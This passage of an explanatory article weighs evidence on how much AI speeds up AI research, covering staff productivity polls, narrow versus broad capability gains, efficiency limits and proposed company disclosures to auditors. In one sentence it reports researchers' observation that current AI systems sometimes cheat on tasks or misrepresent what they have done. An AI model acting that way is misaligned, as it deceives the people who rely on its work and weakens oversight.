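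Linch concludes that AI is speeding up research by far more than the headline figure. That follows if the doubling is real and AI caused most of it. But a 40-fold yearly improvement would be far outside the usual estimates, which is also a reason to look hard for other causes, such as better training data or a period of slow progress beforehand. If the true speed-up is 1.4, algorithms need to improve only about twice as fast as usual.

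### Why more code doesn't mean as much more progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

People can also give very different answers without anyone being wrong. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half on programming and half on planning and interpreting experiments, and AI makes her programming ten times as fast. She could now do her old week's work in 22 hours, so she is 1.8 times as productive. But if she still programs for 20 hours, she produces ten times as much code. Doing that week's work without AI would take 220 hours, so she could also say she is 5.5 times as productive.

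The larger number depends on assuming that all the extra code is worth the time it would have taken to write by hand. Much of it may be programs she wouldn't have bothered to write before. If she tests ten times as many ideas, but the extra ones are worse than those she would have tested anyway, she will make fewer than ten times as many useful discoveries. The eightfold rise in lines of code at Anthropic may overstate the gain in useful work for the same reason.

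Anthropic's index of research work also needs careful interpretation. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller if the 26% is mostly work that wasn't delaying research. According to McCandlish, METR concludes that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

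Adding AI agents also has limits, because they need computing power that could otherwise run experiments, and people may have to check their work. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Fast progress on narrow tasks

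AI might improve very quickly at some tasks and much more slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue.

The narrow tasks are likely those with easily checked results, such as making a program faster, winning a game or proving a theorem. METR's estimate mainly covers such tasks, so it can't show whether progress in broader abilities has sped up as much.

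Even within AI research, progress may come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half of it for calculations that AI can make more efficient and half for calculations that it can't. Making the first half ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to $55 million, but making it a thousand times as efficient only cuts the total to just over $50 million. Progress would look rapid at first and then almost stop, unless AI learned to improve the other half too.

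Some kinds of efficiency also have a natural limit. If software already uses 50% of a chip's potential, further improvements can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less with work that takes many, such as designing new kinds of neural network.

If AI speeds up AI progress only in a narrow area, the speedup could still spread. For example, an AI system trying to score better on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could improve many other abilities.

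So far, the economy shows little sign of a broad acceleration. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI hadn't affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These results partly reflect how slowly companies adopt new tools, so they don't directly measure what AI can do.

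### What companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the information needed to apply the test properly. No company has published one of the most useful figures, the share of its research spending that goes on running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that implies one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of an AI system. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain in total research effort from one point is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems.

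At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for each point to add the required 15%. At 15%, even spending the entire budget that way would fall just short. These percentages come from older studies of different models, so companies would need to update them as well.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for:

- the compute used to train each model since 2024, and the efficiency of their algorithms at several scales;
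- total research spending over time, divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems;
- the number of researchers and engineers, by seniority;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced;
- results from AI systems working on real training problems, compared with people and with mixed teams;
- experiments in which randomly chosen staff get a more capable model, to measure how much each ECI point adds to their research.

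Randomised experiments would help most with the second number in the test, especially if companies measured completed research rather than lines of code. The spending figures would give a better estimate of r. Both numbers can change as AI improves, so companies would have to repeat the measurements.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep much of this secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures to regulators and independent auditors. Existing rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI internally or don't specify what to measure. Confidential reporting would let auditors compare companies without revealing the details to competitors. The public would still have to trust the auditors' judgement, as it does with METR's report.
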